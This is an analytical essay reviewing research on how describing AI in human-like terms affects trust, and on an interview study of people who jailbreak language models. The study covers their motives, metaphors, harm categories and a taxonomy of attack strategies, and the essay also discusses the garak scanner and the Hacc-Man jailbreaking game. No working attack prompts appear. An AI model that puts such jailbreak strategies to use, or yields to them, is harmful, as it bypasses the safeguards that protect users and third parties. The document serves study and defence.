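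The forced choice shows which product someone trusts more but not how much they trust either, so a person who distrusts both looks the same as one who trusts both. Participants also read the two pitches side by side. If "understands" in one pitch made a reader more confident in AI generally, it could have raised their trust in both products equally, and the comparison would not show that effect.

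Bender and Inie worry most about people relying on a system when they shouldn't, but nobody in the experiment used a system or saw any output. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, suggest a better test of reliance. Researchers would give people recommendations from a real system, vary only what they call the system, and measure how often people follow its advice. If some recommendations were wrong, the test could also measure misplaced trust directly.

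### Other experiments on wording and trust

Langer and colleagues found that a system's name can affect trust, though not in the direction that critics of the term "AI" might expect. They first asked 397 people to rate one of ten terms, such as "computer program", "robot" or "artificial intelligence". "Artificial intelligence" scored highest for human-like qualities, at 2.39 out of 5, and was among the highest for general competence, a rating that Bender and Inie cite. But the choice of term made no significant difference when people judged whether a system could do specific tasks better than a human, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing mental illness.

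In a second study, 622 people read about a system, or a human manager, that either assigned maintenance work in a factory or evaluated a call-centre worker from recorded calls. They rated their trust in it from 1 to 7:

| Who or what decides | Evaluating a worker | Assigning work |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
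| Human manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |

People trusted a system called "artificial intelligence" less than one with any other name in the study when it evaluated workers, but slightly more than a "statistical model" when it assigned work. As in Inie's experiment, the task made more difference than the name. The results show that names affect trust, but not that human-likeness is the reason, because the terms also differ in other ways. "Sophisticated" is a compliment, and people may associate "artificial intelligence" with news about job losses.

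Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025) tested a broader kind of framing in *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*. Their 280 Italian participants each read a history of AI, an account of its technical abilities or a recipe for tiramisu, then rated AI systems for medicine, insurance and personal relationships. Trust did not differ significantly by what they had read (p = 0.203). The subject area had a very large effect, with the most trust in insurance and the least in relationships. The researchers call the history "human-centred", but it told the story of the technology and did not describe AI as a person, so this is only indirect evidence about human-like wording.

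The June 2026 experiment by Hou and colleagues comes closer, because they edited the same articles into human-like and plain versions. Participants read seven or eight pages, far more than a short pitch, and their answers counted only if they passed a reading test. Between 162 and 191 people remained in each of the four main groups. Even so, the evidence mostly favoured no difference between the wordings. The method could detect a shift, because for the articles warning of catastrophe, the data fitted a change in people's view of AI's effect on society about 147,000 times better than no change. However, Hou and colleagues did not ask participants whether they would trust a particular product.

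Hou and colleagues also tested whether readers adopted the wording they read. Participants described a picture of a person chatting with a chatbot before and after reading, and the researchers used a language model to count the human-like expressions. For articles about LLMs, they found strong evidence that the two wordings did not differ in their effect on participants' own writing. For articles about recommender systems, the result was inconclusive. This suggests that a single reading is not enough to start the spread of plainer language that Bender and Inie expect.

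Human-like design seems to influence trust more than human-like description does. In *To trust or not to trust a human(-like) AI*, Reuter, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2025) ran two online studies that varied a system's name, appearance, voice and communication style. Participants considered the more human-like systems more trustworthy, and voice mattered slightly more than communication style. The studies still measured judgements rather than behaviour, and their methods differ too much from Inie's to compare the effects directly. But users hear a product's voice every time they use it and may read a description of it only once.

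## How and why people red-team language models

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), Inie talked to people who had spent hours trying to make LLMs fail. Many of them wanted to find jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce output its makers meant to prevent. The study examined what this activity was, why people did it and how they did it. *PLOS ONE* published the final version in January 2025.

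"Red teaming" began as a military term for exercises in which a red team plays the enemy to expose its own side's weaknesses. Security specialists later used it for authorized attacks on computer systems. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, anyone who could write English could attack an LLM, and people posted screenshots of their successes on Twitter and Reddit. According to Mortensen (2025), in the Danish university news item *Ny forskning fra ITU analyserer angreb på store sprogmodeller*, Derczynski's fascination with these attempts led to the study.

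### From interviews to a theory

Researchers who use grounded theory start with data rather than a hypothesis to test. They collect detailed accounts, label what people talk about, group the labels and build an explanation from the groups. They begin analysing after the first interview so that what they learn can shape the next ones. For example, Inie and colleagues had not planned to ask for demonstrations, but the first interview convinced them that concrete examples helped, so they then asked participants to share their screens and attack a model live.

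The researchers held 28 video interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, averaging just under an hour each. They first approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each one to suggest others. The participants included research scientists, software engineers, an artist, a game designer and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. The researchers stopped when new interviews added little to their categories, a point known as saturation. Because participants recommended one another, saturation may only mean that the researchers had heard most of what one network had to say.

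Twenty-four of the 28 interviewees were men. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and only four agreed to an interview. The researchers suggest that fewer women may take part, citing earlier research in which women expressed less interest in tinkering with technology. The recruitment method could also have contributed to the imbalance if women posted less in these forums or attracted less attention there.

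The analysis had three steps. In open coding, the researchers marked more than 2,000 passages with 265 different labels, such as "frustration" and "metaphor: cooking". In axial coding, they sorted the labels into 16 groups and looked for the usual parts of a grounded theory: a central activity, its causes, the circumstances around it, people's strategies and the consequences. In selective coding, they went back to the interviews and decided what belonged in the final model. In that model, red teaming is the central activity, people's motivations and goals are its causes, and the online community and the way people keep records are the circumstances around it.

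After two of the researchers had labelled the first three interviews, they invited one of those interviewees to join the analysis because they valued his knowledge of certain "societal perspectives". This was evidently Stray, whom the acknowledgements list among the participants. The three divided ten interviews between them and labelled two more together, and Inie labelled the last 13 alone. An insider can catch meanings that others miss, but Stray helped interpret other participants' accounts while his own was part of the evidence. The researchers disclose this arrangement but report no measure of how well the three agreed, so it is unclear how much the categories depend on who did the labelling.

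### Testing the definition

Participants had no common name for what they did. Six called it prompt engineering, four red teaming and four prompt injection, while others offered "alchemy", "scrying" and "spellcasting". Inie and colleagues settled on "LLM red teaming" because they found five traits in the interviews: the activity is limit-seeking, non-malicious, manual and a team effort, and it requires an "alchemist mindset".

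"Limit-seeking" separates red teaming from ordinary use. One participant explained that prompt engineers want a model to do what they ask, while red teamers want it to do something its creators did not want. The two overlap, since participants also used LLMs for recipes and games and learned about the models' weaknesses in the process.

The researchers found no malice, but they had largely ruled it out in advance. They recruited people who shared their attacks openly, asked them about their own intentions, and treated red teaming as inherently the work of "ethical hackers". They acknowledge that participants were unlikely to admit to anything illegal. NVIDIA, the chip company that employs Derczynski, states in *Defining LLM Red Teaming* that the activity is "never malicious". This is true by definition, but it doesn't show how many people attack LLMs to do harm.

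The word "manual" also reflects Inie and her co-authors' choice to study how people write prompts by hand, though they knew that automated attacks existed. Automated methods now dominate the research literature. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and classed 190 as automated. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people, most of them doctoral students, who create or reuse collections of test prompts. Twenty saw red teaming as a search through a vast space of possible inputs and judged it by measures such as the share of attacks that succeed.

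Automation also seems to get better results. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users to solve 30 LLM security puzzles on a public platform. Only about 5% of users automated anything, but users solved a puzzle 69.5% of the time when they automated at least part of their work on it, compared with 47.6% when they worked entirely by hand.

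The gap probably overstates the benefit of automation. Mulla and colleagues sorted sessions partly by length, initially labelling those with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so people who gave up after a few tries lowered the manual success rate. On some puzzles that called for creative reasoning, people working by hand were also faster when they succeeded.

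"Manual" therefore accurately describes Inie's participants, but not red teaming as a whole. NVIDIA repeats all five traits, yet it defines red teaming as systematic testing for vulnerabilities and risky behaviour, and doesn't require that a person write the prompts. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives a working definition of it as structured testing, typically in controlled environments with the developer's collaboration, which would exclude most of the hobbyists in Inie's study.

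Even when tests are automated, the people who write the instructions affect how safe a model appears to be. Feffer and colleagues ran 22,500 attacks with the same attacking model and method but different written instructions, which they adapted from five real exercises. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm and less often when they explicitly defined the harm.

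The "team effort" was mostly informal. Participants borrowed and modified one another's ideas and were careful not to take credit for other people's. But the researchers recruited participants through these networks, and their broader definition of red teaming includes sharing the output with peers, so someone who worked alone and published nothing had little chance of appearing in the study.

An "alchemist mindset" means accepting that one may not know why an attack works. One participant recommended thinking of it as magic to "keep yourself honest" and avoid believing one's own hype about the models. Inie told the journalist Eric Dolan that more senior interviewees were more likely to use such language (Dolan 2025, *LLM red teamers*), but the study contains no count to support this. Some participants were also methodical. One scored models in a spreadsheet, and another planned tests as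 a grid, with approaches on one side and sensitive attributes such as race or gender on the other.

The definition is therefore most informative about limit-seeking and the alchemist mindset. The other three traits depend a good deal on how the researchers chose their subject and participants.

### Motives and working habits

Most participants attacked LLMs in their own time because they enjoyed it. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Another described a "trance state" of trial and error that could take up an hour or two. Many were also worried about what might happen if nobody tested the models openly. One wanted the public to see that the head of OpenAI did not have the technology under control.

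Others had more practical reasons. Some tested models for a living, and one hoped to be hired to do so. Social credit was another motive, and one participant's joke post reached about 100,000 people. Inie and colleagues separate these motivations from goals, which were to play games with the model, make something worth sharing or discover risks.

People who test for fun may favor failures that are amusing or easy to share, which are not necessarily the most serious. Professional teams could correct for this, but those in the study also relied on Twitter to collect methods.

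The community was small and scattered across Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack. One participant estimated its active core at "maybe at most like a dozen people on Twitter". Most of its knowledge existed as screenshots. Most participants kept no orderly record of their prompts or results, although many thought they should. They relied on intuition built through practice, usually spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, and stopped when the output seemed good enough.

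These habits make reports of success hard to assess. When the interviewers asked one participant whether any model could be provoked into misbehaving, he said yes and could not recall a time he had failed. His answer would be stronger evidence if he had logged every attempt. The live demonstrations help a little because the researchers could watch how people worked, but participants could choose what to demonstrate.

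Participants most often described the model as a fortress, with walls, guards and back doors. Others described it as an object to push into a corner, a vehicle to steer, a cake with morality "baked into" it, or a captive. The study's title echoes a participant who compared the opening prompts to summoning something that one must then will to act. The fortress metaphor suits attacks on a system that holds private records, which can be stolen. It suits attempts to elicit offensive text less well, because an LLM generates each insult in response to a prompt rather than retrieving it from a store.

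The demon and the captive are the kind of agent-like descriptions that Inie has argued against elsewhere, but here she and her co-authors treat them as evidence of how people make sense of a system they cannot see into. At least one participant also had misgivings and, after talking about subjugating AI agents, asked the interviewers not to attach a name to the remark.

### Disagreements about harm

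Several participants doubted that offensive language, which had received the most media attention, was the most harmful kind of output. The harms they raised most often were misinformation, automated hacking and the ease of attacking any system that takes written instructions. One of them considered offensive language commercially important for a customer service bot but was "less convinced" that it had deep theoretical importance. The same participant described a split between people worried about "murder bots" and people worried about "racist bots", and called the split silly because nobody knew how to solve either problem.

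Inie and colleagues drew two distinctions from these conversations. One is whether the person writing the prompt wants harmful output. The other is whether that person or someone else is on the receiving end. Together they give four combinations, shown here with some of the participants' examples:

| | The prompter is on the receiving end | Someone else is on the receiving end |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm intended** | Cheating at homework, ideas for tax evasion | Phone scams, bullying on social media |
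| **Harm not intended** | Relying on false information | Reinforcing bias against a group |

The distinctions help explain why people disagree about how serious a failure is. Someone who goads a chatbot for twenty exchanges until it produces an insult is unlikely to be shocked by it. But someone who extracts another person's private data the same way exposes that person, however many exchanges it took.

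The grid is less useful for showing who is ultimately harmed. For example, it puts tax evasion on the prompter's side, although other taxpayers lose by it. The researchers partly allow for this by calling the person on the receiving end the "subject" instead of the "victim". They also caution that the list is incomplete because they did not ask about harms directly.

### The taxonomy

Inie and her co-authors also classified the methods that participants described. They reread 190 passages labelled "strategy" and 134 labelled "tool", compared them, and sorted them into specific techniques and broader strategies. Most technique names are the participants' own words, while the researchers named the strategies and the five families that contain them.

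| Family | What it concerns | Strategies | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | The form of the text | 3 | 15 |
| Rhetoric | Argument and persuasion | 2 | 5 |
| Possible worlds | Imagined settings | 2 | 3 |
| Fictionalizing | Genres, stories and roles | 3 | 7 |
| Stratagems | The handling of the session as a whole | 2 | 5 |

One of the 35 techniques appears under two strategies, so there are 34 distinct ones. These counts depend on how finely the researchers divided what 28 people told them. The study did not measure which techniques were most common or most successful.

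Other researchers have produced different taxonomies. Liu and colleagues sorted 78 prompts from one website into ten patterns, and Yu and colleagues watched 92 people of varying experience and identified eight approaches. Inie and colleagues observe that most categories in other taxonomies overlap with theirs, and conclude that later work "only" confirms their findings. The overlap is encouraging, but the groups may have classified many of the same widely shared prompts.

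The conclusion also doesn't extend to all jailbreaking. *Navigating the Risks* (2024), a survey of threats to AI agents, divides jailbreaking into manual design, automated optimization, exploits of known weaknesses in safety training, and changes to the model's internal parameters. Inie's taxonomy describes in detail what people do by hand, but it is of little use for understanding automated optimization and has no category for changes to the parameters.

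The researchers expected individual techniques to become outdated faster than strategies. A technique may depend on a quirk of one model, and developers can remove the quirk once someone publishes it. Participants saw methods stop working from week to week during the study. Strategies draw on more general features of language, such as the difficulty of deciding what is appropriate in a particular context. One participant expected this problem to be harder to fix.

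By the paper's final version, many of the techniques no longer worked on the most popular models. In 2025 Inie told Dolan that "the general theory has held well". This is plausible, but nobody in the study retested the strategies on newer models, so the evidence is mainly that the strategies resemble categories in later research.

Inie also sees a risk in fixing the models. One participant worried that if false statements became rare enough, users would forget what they looked like and stop checking. Inie raised this with Mortensen and asked whether it might be safer to leave the output "a little dumber". That depends on how much less carefully people check. If errors fall by 90% and users catch half the share they used to, fewer errors still get through than before, unless users had been catching nearly all of them.

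### garak and Hacc-Man

Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) present *garak*, a free program that automates part of red teaming. The name is short for Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit. A user connects it to an LLM or chatbot, and it sends many test prompts, grouped by the weakness they test for. These weaknesses include producing toxic text, repeating training data and recommending software packages that do not exist. Separate detectors then check whether each response is a failure, and the program compiles a report.

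Derczynski and colleagues want garak to help people explore a model's weaknesses, and they consider it "pointless" to treat its results as a benchmark, a standard test for ranking models. In their view, a response is a failure only if it breaks a policy for the model's intended use. A violent scene might be acceptable from a tool for novelists but not from one for children.

Inie is the last of the five authors. The paper does not describe each author's contribution, so her co-authorship is not evidence that she wrote any of the software. Her interviews support several of the paper's arguments, including that attacks go out of date quickly and that testers depend on online communities and personal skill. The paper also cites the interviews when it compares garak to professional red teams, which likewise try many kinds of attack against many kinds of weakness to find where a model fails.

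The scanner garak, which Inie worked on, is meant to aid human assessment, consistent with her view of red teaming as a craft. In the final version of the interview study, she and her colleagues write that elements of the craft "are lost if we reduce it to an automated process". According to NVIDIA, people discover new weaknesses, and garak stores them and checks whether other models share them. It now covers more than 120 categories of vulnerability. A failed test reveals a weakness, but a perfect score does not prove that a model is secure, because developers may have patched it against those particular prompts.

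That division isn't strict, because garak can also generate new attacks. Its attack generator is a small language model trained on conversations in which people had provoked failures, so it imitates some of what human testers do. In Derczynski and colleagues' tests, it drew toxic text from all seven target models, at rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B. The exact rates mean little today, because the targets are old and another program judged the toxicity, but the results suggest that a program can learn part of red-teaming from examples.

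Automation could also affect the testers. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should complement human judgement and leave room for red teamers to develop their skills. Inie has a similar, wider concern about what people lose when they hand complex mental work to AI.

*Hacc-Man* (Valentim, Falk and Inie, 2024) describes a jailbreaking game that invites the public to try red teaming by hand, either online or in a 1980s-style arcade cabinet. Players choose one of six chatbots and try to make it break its instructions, for example by getting a car dealership's bot to offer them a free car. The game is meant to make people more aware of the risks of using LLMs in everyday systems and more confident in dealing with LLMs. It casts players as intruders instead of people asking for help, and its designers hope this change of power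 will raise their confidence.

They also want to study jailbreaking as creative problem solving, since it has a clearer test of success than most design tasks. The game stores both failed and successful attempts, along with players' age, gender and experience with LLMs. It could therefore supply much of what the interviews lacked, including novices, more women and a full record of what people tried. But it detects wins by comparing the output with solutions that Valentim and colleagues entered in advance, so it may miss unexpected solutions. Their 2024 paper presents the design but does not report how people played or whether they became more confident.
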